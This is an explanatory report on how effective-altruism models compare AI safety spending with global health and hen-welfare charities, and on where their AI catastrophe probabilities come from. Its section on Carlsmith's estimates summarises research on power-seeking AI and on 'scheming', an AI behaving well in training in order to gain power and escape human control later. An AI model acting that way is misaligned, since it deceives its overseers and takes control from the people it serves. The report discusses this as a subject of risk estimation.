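# Models that compare AI safety with global health and animal welfare, and the AI risk estimates they use

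## From a probability of AI catastrophe to a cost per life saved

Cross-cause cost-effectiveness models estimate, in a single unit, how much good a dollar does in different fields of charity. Most of them come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they give away. The models usually compare global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Global health, which includes mosquito nets, vaccines and vitamin supplements, has the best data. Animal welfare in these models mostly means farm animals, and includes campaigns to get egg producers to stop keeping hens in cages. The global catastrophes include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and disasters that advanced AI might cause. AI safety is the research and policy work aimed at preventing those AI disasters.

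AI safety, global health and animal welfare have no common measure of success. A health charity can estimate deaths averted, a hen campaign can count birds out of cages, and an AI safety group can at best name a probability that it hopes to have lowered. Any choice of where to give $1,000 therefore implies an exchange rate between a child's life, a year of a hen's life and a small reduction in extinction risk, even if the donor has never worked it out. Rethink Priorities' main argument for explicit models is that without one, people fall back on intuition and nobody can check the result, including the person who reached it. Rethink Priorities also runs a donation fund on such a model, so it has an interest in the argument. The usual alternative is to divide money among the fields by rule of thumb and do careful arithmetic only within each. By Rethink Priorities' count, this approach accounted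 for 98% of the effort that effective altruists put into setting priorities in 2025.

Three organisations matter most here. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates what health programmes in poor countries achieve per dollar, and approved $418 million of grants in its 2025 grantmaking year. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has worked out weights for comparing animals with humans and built several models that cover AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving (2025), a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has helped its founding donors give away over $4 billion. It picks causes by their importance, their neglectedness (how little money they already get) and their tractability.

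### What a life costs in global health

GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for infant vaccination, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. These are averages over its grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500.

The estimated cost of saving a life with nets is about $5,500, although a net costs only about $6. GiveWell (2021) explained the difference using a grant it made in 2020 for nets in Guinea, when a net cost about $4.50 and saving a life cost about $4,500. That $4,500 paid for 1,001 nets. GiveWell estimated that 79% of them would be used, covering 1.8 people each, or 1,431 people in total. Twelve of those people would die in a normal year from all causes, and the nets would reduce that to about 11.4. Over the 2.1 years that a net gives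 protection, this would save 1.3 lives. GiveWell then lowered the figure to 1.0, because other funders move some of their money elsewhere when a new donor contributes.

Researchers can check most of the steps in GiveWell's estimates by surveying households about net use or running trials on mortality, though GiveWell still calls the estimates "often highly uncertain". AI safety has no comparable checks, so researchers multiply a few numbers to estimate the cost per life saved.

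### The common formula

In one form or another, most of the models contain this:

**life-years saved per dollar = (p × r × L) ÷ C**

- *p* is the AI risk input, the probability of AI catastrophe that the model takes as given. Modellers take it from surveys and forecasts, or supply their own guess.
- *r* is tractability, the share of that probability that the money removes. If *p* is 5% and *r* is 1%, the money lowers the risk from 5% to 4.95%.
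- *L* is the number of life-years at stake, meaning all the years that people would live if the catastrophe did not happen. It can cover only people alive today or include future generations, which makes it enormously larger.
- *C* is the cost in dollars.

The product *p × r* is the absolute reduction in risk. Modellers usually state it in basis points (each a one-in-ten-thousand change in the probability of catastrophe) or microdooms (each a one-in-a-million change).

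Many published estimates of *p* are for existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction but also other permanent losses of most of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. A modeller who multiplies a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by the world's population therefore overstates expected deaths, because people survive in some of those futures. Timing also matters, because today's adults would lose few life-years in an extinction sixty years from now.

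### A break-even example

The formula is easiest to use backwards, to calculate how much AI safety work would have to achieve to match GiveWell's charities, counting only people alive now. This avoids having to guess how much the work does achieve.

At about $5,000 per life, $1 billion given to GiveWell's charities saves 200,000 people. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting extinction risk by 0.0025 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 8 billion), or 0.25 basis points, saves the same number on average. To match GiveWell's charities, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to remove 1/2,000 of the risk if the risk is 5%, or 1/200 of it if the risk is 0.5%.

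GiveWell's current figures move the bar a little in both directions:

| Cost per life | Lives saved by $1 billion | Break-even cut in extinction risk | As a share of a 5% risk | As a share of a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,500 (vitamin A) | 286,000 | 0.36 basis points | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| $5,000 (round figure) | 200,000 | 0.25 basis points | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| $5,500 (nets) | 182,000 | 0.23 basis points | 0.045% | 0.45% |
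| $8,000 (nets, less malarial areas) | 125,000 | 0.16 basis points | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The last row comes from an imaginary case that GiveWell uses to explain marginal funding. The first $1 million of nets goes where malaria is worst and saves lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million goes to places with less malaria, at $8,000 each. The $1 billion in the example is more than two years of GiveWell's grants at the 2025 rate, so it would probably raise the cost per life saved. Past giving also suggests a higher cost. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the grantmaker's earlier commitments of more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations have saved over 100,000 lives, about half the figure in the example, though some of that money may not have had its full effect yet. If saving a life through global health costs more, AI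 safety can match it with fewer lives saved per dollar. AI safety also has diminishing returns, which nobody has measured.

Counting life-years rather than lives raises the break-even cut in risk. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, malaria kills mostly children under five, and a small child has more years to lose than the average person. If a child saved by a net lives 60 more years and the average person alive today has 40 left, then 200,000 children account for 12 million life-years and the whole population for 320 billion. The break-even cut then rises from 0.25 to 0.375 basis points.

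These models rank options by expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 0.25 basis point cut in extinction risk has the same expected value as saving 200,000 lives, but in 39,999 cases out of 40,000 the billion dollars makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. Spending the money on nets almost certainly saves a large number of children. A donor who dislikes gambles may reasonably prefer the nets at equal expected value, and several of the later models include that preference.

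The same arithmetic can be used to check other estimates. Effective Altruism New Zealand's undated page *AI Safety* puts the cost of saving a life through AI safety work at $1.06 to $1,200, without giving a source for the range. Counting only people alive today, $1 billion would have to reduce the risk by about one basis point to save lives at $1,200 each, which is four times the break-even figure. To save lives at $1.06 each, it would have to reduce the risk by nearly 12 percentage points, more than twice the total risk in the 5% case. The low estimate could be right for the first few million dollars, or if future generations are counted, but it cannot be right for a large donor's effect on people alive today.

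### Bringing in the hens

Health economists compare death with illness using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to either. An early death counts as one DALY for each year of life lost, and a year of illness counts as a fraction of a DALY, depending on severity. The benefits of bed nets and AI safety are fairly easy to measure in DALYs, but the benefits of improving hens' lives are not, because the scale has no value for a year in a cage.

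*How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted* (Fischer 2024) treats the conversion as a conceptual problem to solve before making any estimates. Bob Fischer led Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which ran from 2021 to 2023 and produced the weights that most later modelers use or dispute. A moral weight is the value given to a unit of one being's welfare relative to a human's. The project assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Under these assumptions, Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* equates an animal's moral weight with its capacity for welfare, which is its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. The welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states the animal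 can be in at a given time. Only this range matters when valuing a reform that improves a year of an animal's life.

The intensity of an animal's pain can't be measured directly, so Rethink Priorities searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for over 90 traits that might accompany stronger feelings, such as parental care and the ability to drop a learned response once it is no longer rewarded. It combined the results in several models by Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times on randomly drawn inputs to show the spread of results. It then adjusted for how fast each species may experience time and for the probability that it is sentient. On a scale where humans are 1, the median is 0.332 for chickens (5th to 95th percentile range 0.002 to 0.869) and 0.031 for shrimp (0 to 1.149, which extends above the human value).

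Rethink Priorities illustrates how to convert a welfare range to DALYs with a hen whose range is 10% of a human's. In the example, human welfare runs from −50 to 50, with 50 an average person in full health, and the hen's runs from −5 to 5. A hen in a conventional cage lives at −2.5 and a cage-free hen at −1.25, so the reform gains 1.25 points per hen per year. One DALY is the loss of 50 points for a year, so the gain is 1.25 ÷ 50, or 0.025 DALYs. With the project's median range of 0.332 instead of 10%, the gain is 0.083 DALYs.

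If a child's life saved is worth 60 DALYs and costs $5,500, nets avert a DALY for about $92. A hen campaign is then as cost-effective as nets if it moves a hen out of a cage for a year for about $7.60. This break-even price is about $20 at the 95th percentile of the chicken estimate and under five cents at the 5th. The placements at −2.5 and −1.25 are also illustrative, as is the symmetry of the scale. If a hen's range ran from −9 to 1, the same proportional improvement would be worth 0.045 DALYs instead of 0.025.

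Researchers disagree about how far to trust these weights. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the project scores traits as present or absent when many come in degrees, that the literature has gaps for many species, and that the researchers used their own judgement to choose which models and traits to include. Fischer agreed with all of these objections, called the models "toy models", and said low confidence is right for the alternatives as much as for his own numbers. He added that the errors run in different directions, since filling the gaps would raise some species' weights and scoring traits by degree would lower others.

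He does defend the project's starting point, which is to assume that welfare ranges are similar unless there is evidence for a difference. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement of its fund, one reader argued that it is reasonable to think welfare is proportional to neuron count. That would put a shrimp's welfare range at about a millionth of a human's, some 30,000 times below the project's median. Brobin accepts the objection that many neurons may serve tasks like reasoning and have nothing to do with feeling. No experiment has yet settled which starting point is better.

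Multiplying the weight by the probability of sentience causes no problem under plain expected value. But some donors care about the difference between a 50% chance that a hen feels anything, which is a gamble, and a certain weight of 0.5. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for its current model therefore keeps the probability and the weight separate.

### The inputs that can move a ranking

Four inputs can change the ranking of the three fields: the AI risk estimate, the tractability of that risk, the size of the future and the moral weights. The formula multiplies the risk by its tractability, so halving either has the same effect. But there are many published estimates of AI risk, even if they disagree, while tractability is mostly guesswork. Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating for goals like reducing the risk of bioterrorism, where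 results are hard to measure, and relies more on qualitative comparison there. Rethink Priorities lists both AI risk and tractability among the weak points of its model, and warns that small changes in how it splits extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift a significant part of its recommended allocation.

If a donor gives any real weight to the period beyond 500 years, the size of the future outweighs any plausible correction to the price of a net. In the examples in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, funds that reduce extinction risk have effects of around 10^32 life-years in that period, while GiveWell has a total score of about 20,000. Moral weights don't affect the comparison between nets and AI safety, at least as long as the lives at stake are human. They do determine how hen welfare ranks, and the value of a cage-free year changes more than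 400-fold between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the moral weight estimate for chickens.

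## Where the AI risk probabilities come from

There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so every AI risk input in these models starts as somebody's judgement. Some people split the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Others start from past events that resemble the arrival of very capable AI, or collect forecasts from many people and take the median. Almost all the figures below date from 2020 to 2023, before today's AI systems existed. The figures range from 0.0001% to over 77%, though not all of them are for the same event or deadline.

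### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) looked at one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems that seek power over humans and permanently lose control of them. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He split the route into six premises and gave each a probability of coming true by 2070 if the earlier ones do.

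1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, that understand what gaining power would do for them, and that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. 65%. This comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to put in theirs.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. 80%. The other 20% mostly covers a world that gets the same work done with collections of narrow, specialised tools.
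3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. 40%. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment (getting an AI's aims to match what its makers intend) to be very hard. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he expects testing to expose many problems first.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%. Smaller failures would probably come first and give people a chance to react, but developers differ a lot in how careful they are.
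5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. 40%. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still a long way from losing control of the world.
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe. 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that skip one of the premises. He leaves out other AI disasters, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people power. He got a range of about 1% to about 40% by using low and high values for every premise, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood.

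In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not say in the report which premises' probabilities had changed. This matters to modellers because safety research can plausibly make alignment easier (premise 3) but has little effect on whether anyone can build the systems (premise 1). A modeller who thinks premise 1 is certain and keeps his other five numbers from 2021 gets 7.9%.

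Long chains like this may bias the answer downwards. People hesitate to give any single step a probability as high as 98%, and when they estimate a later step, they find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in six. One reviewer of the report thought the framing was backwards, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and put the risk above 77%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) maps the premises onto narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a claim like that on existing systems, which they can't do with premise 5.

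In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gave another well-known estimate, a 25% chance that an advanced AI would perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. The estimate applies only if people use the standard methods of the time to train a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human system that understands its own situation, on long, varied, real-world tasks. His main worry is that many more goals would give an AI a reason to behave well until it has power than would lead it to behave well for its own sake. But scheming takes extra reasoning that training may penalise, and it may not work, because training could keep changing the AI's goals anyway. A scheming AI would also still have to escape human control and win, so the 25% bears on only one part of premises 3 and 4, and using it as the probability of catastrophe would be a mistake.

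### The same premises, put to superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for their own probabilities on the six premises. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on near-term political and economic questions. They worked alone at first, then challenged each other on a shared platform, and gave their final probabilities in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

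| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build the systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humans lose power for good | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
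| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters put the first three premises together at 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They see a fair chance that people will build powerful systems that are hard to align, but think people would almost certainly keep control of them. Their disagreement with Carlsmith is therefore mostly about how the world responds once things start to go wrong. Premise 6 is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out, and a forecasting record doesn't help much with it. If his 95% for that premise replaced their 40%, the product of their probabilities would be 0.5%.

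The superforecasters' directly stated total was 1%, five times the 0.2% that results from multiplying their median answers for each premise. The two figures can differ because a person who gives a high number on one premise may give high numbers on others too. The gap may also be a small instance of the bias against long chains of premises. A modeller could justify using either figure as the superforecasters' estimate from this exercise. Good Judgment also asked about longer periods. The group gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what people can) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Those answers imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200.

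Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he doubted how far the superforecasters' record applies to events decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### Ord's one in ten, and reference classes

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. He estimated the total risk from all causes at one in six, so AI makes up about 60% of the total.

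Forecasters often advise starting from how often similar things have happened, before considering the details. Freitas-Groff tries this for superhuman AGI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, an essay that Open Philanthropy published. He collects groups of past events that AGI's arrival might belong to, and estimates how often the events in each group ended in extinction or in a newcomer taking over resources.

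The results depend heavily on the comparison. When a much more capable species appears, as humans did, other species die out at an average rate of 6.7% in his weighted data, with a maximum of 67% for large animals after humans reached a new region. For threats to humanity that scientists have tried to measure, such as asteroids and supernovae, the average is about 0.005%. Threatening inventions give 3.9%, but no invention has caused human extinction, so that number comes mostly from the starting assumption in the statistics. He uses a standard one, which gives a probability of 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) after *n* inventions without an extinction. Ten inventions give 4.5% and eighty give 0.6%, so the estimate depends on a judgment about which inventions to count.

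Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction by 2070 range from 0.03% to 4%, with extremes of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His averages for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control range from 16% to 26%. He places existential risk between the extinction and control figures, because it includes permanent disempowerment but not every transfer of control. He describes the work as rough and intends the ranges as a starting point for people to adjust.

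### Experts against superforecasters

The largest collection of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament with 169 people from June to October 2022. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win prizes for good explanations. Rose Hadshar and the Institute summarised the AI results. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

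| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. In a follow-up survey, people gave their forecasts again on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070. The superforecasters who answered went from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts went from 2% to 6%, which is still six times the superforecasters' figure.

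It is hard to say whose forecasts to trust. The Institute can't check a forecast for 2100, so it paid people partly for correctly guessing what the other participants would forecast. The best guessers gave lower risks in both groups. The top fifth of the experts had a median extinction risk of 0.24%, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters also guessed better mainly when predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and talk to each other a lot.

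After four months, neither side had materially changed the other's mind through discussion, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post, said that there was barely any arguing in their subgroup and that people had put much less effort into the estimates than readers tend to assume. The forecasts are from 2022, so a modeller who cites the 2025 journal article as a recent estimate would be out by three years.

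The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, whom it picked because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of that gap comes from how the Institute chose the participants, so the two numbers are better used as the ends of a range than as estimates of what experts in general believe.

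Even so, both groups in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the catastrophic risks. Evidently, people can think a risk is small and still think it gets too little money. The one exception to AI coming first was a question about how to spend $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts, where the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first.

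### The average risk and the typical risk

Most of these estimates are single numbers. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, argues that a single number hides important information. Bates has a background in health economics and posts as Froolow on the Effective Altruism Forum. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's own central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Bates first looked for models that give a probability for each step to an AI catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it.

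Bates then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. He used Carlsmith's premises but took AGI as given, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. When he asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

Next he ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picked one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The geometric mean (multiply all *N* results and take the *N*th root) was 1.6%.

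The results bunch at the low end because a low answer at any step makes the whole product low, and high answers at other steps can't offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the total at 1.3%.

Bates concluded that the best estimate is 1.6% and that most experts overestimate the risk by almost a factor of ten. This doesn't follow, at least for the models this report covers. His simulation shows how the risk is spread out, but it draws each step independently, and the average of a product of independent draws equals the product of their averages. So the plain average of his simulated worlds has to stay near 18.7% (he puts it at around 15%).

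If the risk from AI is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05% and the geometric mean is 1%. Calculating expected deaths requires the arithmetic mean, because nearly all the expected deaths come from the 10% case. Cost-effectiveness models that rank options by expected value need it for the same reason.

There is a decent case for geometric means when several equally well-informed people estimate the same quantity. Some forecasters recommend taking the geometric mean of their odds, though Ord disagreed when this came up in the comments on the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*. The choice of mean therefore depends on whether the 42 answers are noisy estimates of one true risk or a rough picture of how different the world could turn out to be. Bates treats them as the latter when he talks about low-risk and high-risk worlds, and in that case the arithmetic mean gives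 the expected value.

He lists the independent draws as a weakness. If alignment and containment tend to be easy in the same worlds, combining answers from different people loses that correlation and makes both the average and the spread wrong. He also keeps the model's structure fixed. One critic on the forum argued that accounting for doubts about the structure would raise the estimate substantially. Another essay allowed for the possibility that people solve alignment before a catastrophe can happen, which lowered the risk by about a third.

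*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats humanity's protection as a set of layers that must all fail for doom to occur. Someone with no idea whether a layer will hold might give each a 50% chance and, with four layers, get about a 6% chance of doom. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that total ignorance should lead to a higher figure than this, because of how the layers relate to each other. He also distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. A modeller who treats the 6% as a measured risk confuses the two.

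### From a published figure to a model input

A model usually needs the chance of a particular event in a particular year, the share of that chance that money can remove, and a measure of the uncertainty in both. None of these authors provide this. The table compares the main estimates. Its yearly rates are the constant annual risks, starting in 2022, that would produce each total.

| Forecast | Event | By | Total | Yearly rate |
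|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2120 | 10% | 0.11% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% | 0.11% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Same | 2070 | over 10% | over 0.22% |
| Superforecasters on the premises, 2023 | Same | 2070 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Freitas-Groff | Extinction from AGI | 2070 | 0.03% to 4% | 0.0006% to 0.085% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
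| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics, 2023 | Same | 2100 | 0.12% | 0.0015% |
| Bates, 2022 | Catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if AGI exists | no date | 18.7% average, 1.6% geometric mean | none |

**Catastrophe to extinction.** The tournament's forecasts support converting a risk of catastrophe into a risk of extinction, but only under its own definition of catastrophe. Its extinction forecasts for 2100 are 18% of the catastrophe forecasts among superforecasters and 25% among experts. The tournament defines catastrophe as mass death, whereas Carlsmith defines it as humanity losing power, which people might survive. He doesn't say how often they would. If a quarter of his scenarios end in extinction,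 his 5% becomes 1.3%, but that fraction would be the modeller's own assumption. Even Hadshar's careful comparison lists Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's 5% in the rows for extinction, with a footnote that Ord's definition is broader. A model that counts the long-run future can understate the risk if it uses an extinction figure, which leaves out futures in which humanity survives but never recovers its prospects.

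**Converting a total risk to a yearly rate.** If the total risk over *n* years is *P*, the constant yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). For 10% over the 48 years from 2022 to 2070 this gives 0.22% a year, and for 5% it gives 0.11%. However, none of the forecasters thinks the risk is constant. Only the tournament has forecasts for several dates, so it is the only source that shows how the rate changes. The experts' median extinction forecasts imply about 0.0025% a year up to 2030, 0.054% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.038% a year after that. A constant rate of 0.04% is about sixteen times the experts' rate up to 2030. The superforecasters' rate rises throughout, from about 0.00001% a year to 0.0015% and then 0.007%.

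The estimates can also go out of date. If the annual risk is constant, a 10% risk estimated in 2022 would have fallen to 9.2% by 2026, because four years have passed without a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the dangerous systems haven't been built yet has no reason to lower the estimate.

Estimates conditional on AGI must be multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in time. Forecasters have published many estimates of that chance, but their definitions of AGI vary.

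Bates's survey gives a modeller a ready-made distribution, with the problems above, but anyone starting from Carlsmith has to make one up. Suppose a modeller treats his 1% and 40% as the 5th and 95th percentiles and fits a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median is then 6% and the mean 12%, more than double his 5% point estimate. Carlsmith was using 1% and 40% to test how much his answer moved, and he never called them percentiles or suggested a curve. A reader of the finished model would probably not notice that the choice of curve had doubled the risk.

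These forecasts offer almost no information on tractability, the part of the total risk that money can remove. Carlsmith states that he doesn't address what people could do to lower the risk. The tournament's questions covered how to divide money between risks, but not how much risk the money would remove. Bates thinks it hardly matters whether the risk is 1% or 10%, because many projects remain that are cheap enough to be worth funding either way. That could be true of the best projects, but he doesn't estimate what any of them would cost.

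The total risk can still set an upper limit on the benefit of reducing it. The lowest AI estimate that Hadshar lists for any date after 2030 is Fodor's 0.0005% chance of extinction by 2120. Removing all of that risk would save, on average, 40,000 of the people alive today, a fifth of the number that $1 billion would save through GiveWell's charities in the break-even example.

An early attempt at this conversion, GiveWell's 2015 *Differential technological development*, asked whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of extinction. It used a survey from a 2008 conference, in which the median participant put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, with 5 points of that from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over 85 years gives about 0.16 points a year. The author assumed that safe advanced AI would end those other risks, so each year sooner it arrived would lower the total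 risk by that much. The author also supposed that 20 more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%, so each lost year of research would add 0.125 points. On these numbers, faster progress slightly lowered the total risk. If 15 years of research were enough to halve the AI risk, each lost year would add 0.167 points and the conclusion would reverse. The conclusion therefore depended on a guess about how many years the research would take, for which the author had no data. The author also had little confidence in the survey.

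Carlsmith's chain does at least let a modeller specify which premise the money would affect. If a programme lowered premise 3 (alignment is much harder) from 40% to 39%, and nothing else changed, his total would fall by 0.13 percentage points, or about 13 basis points. With the superforecasters' numbers, lowering the same premise from 58% to 57% would reduce the total by only 0.36 basis points, about 36 times less, because they expect people to contain the failures anyway. The modeller still has to guess how much it would cost to lower premise 3 by one point.

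## Short calculations that set AI safety against GiveWell charities

Forum calculations usually guess how much one more AI safety worker lowers the total risk, without estimating what it costs to make alignment easier, and then convert that reduction into lives and donations. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, one microdoom saves an average of 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Saving that many people through GiveWell's charities at $5,000 each costs $40 million, the same exchange rate as in the break-even example.

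### Microdooms per worker

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum uses three models to estimate how much the next worker adds. Its author calls the models extremely naive and assumes an existential risk from AI above 20%. All three models start from a field of 350 people.

The first model has diminishing returns. It assumes that 100,000 workers would cut the risk by 20 percentage points and that the effect grows with the logarithm of the workforce. The next worker then removes 49 microdooms. That result fits this formula:

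**risk removed by *n* workers = 20% × ln(*n*) ÷ ln(100,000)**

Going from 350 to 351 workers reduces the risk by about 20% ÷ (350 × 11.5), or 0.005 percentage points. By the same formula, the first 350 workers have already reduced it by about 10 percentage points, and the second person to join the field reduced it by 1.2 points alone, which is hard to believe.

The second model assumes that the current 350 people have cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and that the effect follows a Pareto distribution, with 10% of them accounting for 90% of it. Workers then remove 286 microdooms each on average, which is above the 90th percentile, while the median worker removes 31.

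In the third model, risk falls linearly with the number of people. An increase from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, so each new person removes about 10 microdooms.

| Model | Microdooms per worker | Lives saved, people alive today | Value at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | 10 | 80,000 | $400 million |
| Diminishing returns | 49 | 392,000 | $2.0 billion |
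| Pareto, 10th percentile | 14 | 112,000 | $560 million |
| Pareto, median | 31 | 248,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Pareto, 90th percentile | 269 | 2.2 million | $10.8 billion |

The author concludes that one more worker removes at least one microdoom, and that GiveWell would probably recommend only AI safety groups if its only goal were to save as many lives as possible. But every model starts by assuming a fall in risk of 10 or 20 percentage points, and the rest of the calculation is mostly division. The author gives no evidence for either number.

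### A calculator for one career

Hazem (2026) instead tried to find a lower bound in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* He was a first-year university student choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to give away the profits. He built a spreadsheet with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and chose inputs he considered very conservative.

| Input | Default | Where it comes from |
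|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | A misattributed forecast (see below) |
| Tractability | 5% of the risk removed per doubling of total research effort | A forum comment that suggested 5% to 10% |
| Working time | 3.6 years, from graduation in 2029 to AGI in about 2033 | An AGI forecast |
| Output | 1.7 researcher-years, out of about 15,000 for the whole field | Norwegian data on academic productivity |
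| Replaceability | 30% of the work would not happen otherwise | His own judgement |
| People at stake | About 90 billion | Birth rates and a guess at other extinction risks |
| Permanence | 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is permanent | Partly a RAND study that found extinction hard to cause |
| GiveWell's cost per life | $4,000 | GiveWell's published range |

The 90 billion includes future generations. About 3.3 billion people are born per generation, and Hazem assumes a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. The expected number of future births is then 3.3 billion ÷ 0.02, or 165 billion. Halving that for permanence and adding the eight billion people alive today gives about 90 billion.

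He also discounts donations to GiveWell's charities. If AGI arrives and goes well, AI would soon have saved the same child from malaria anyway, so he counts only 10% of the donation's value. If AGI causes a catastrophe, the child gains about two years of life instead of 58. Averaging over his AGI forecast, he estimates that a donation keeps 74% of its value, which raises the cost per life saved from $4,000 to about $5,400.

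The calculator estimates that one career does as much good as donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities, taken at face value. After the markdown, someone would have to donate $5.1 million a year until AGI arrives to do as much good. Multiplying the rounded defaults by hand gives about $6.6 million, so the spreadsheet probably uses a step or more precise inputs that the written account leaves out. The reruns below scale the published $13.6 million.

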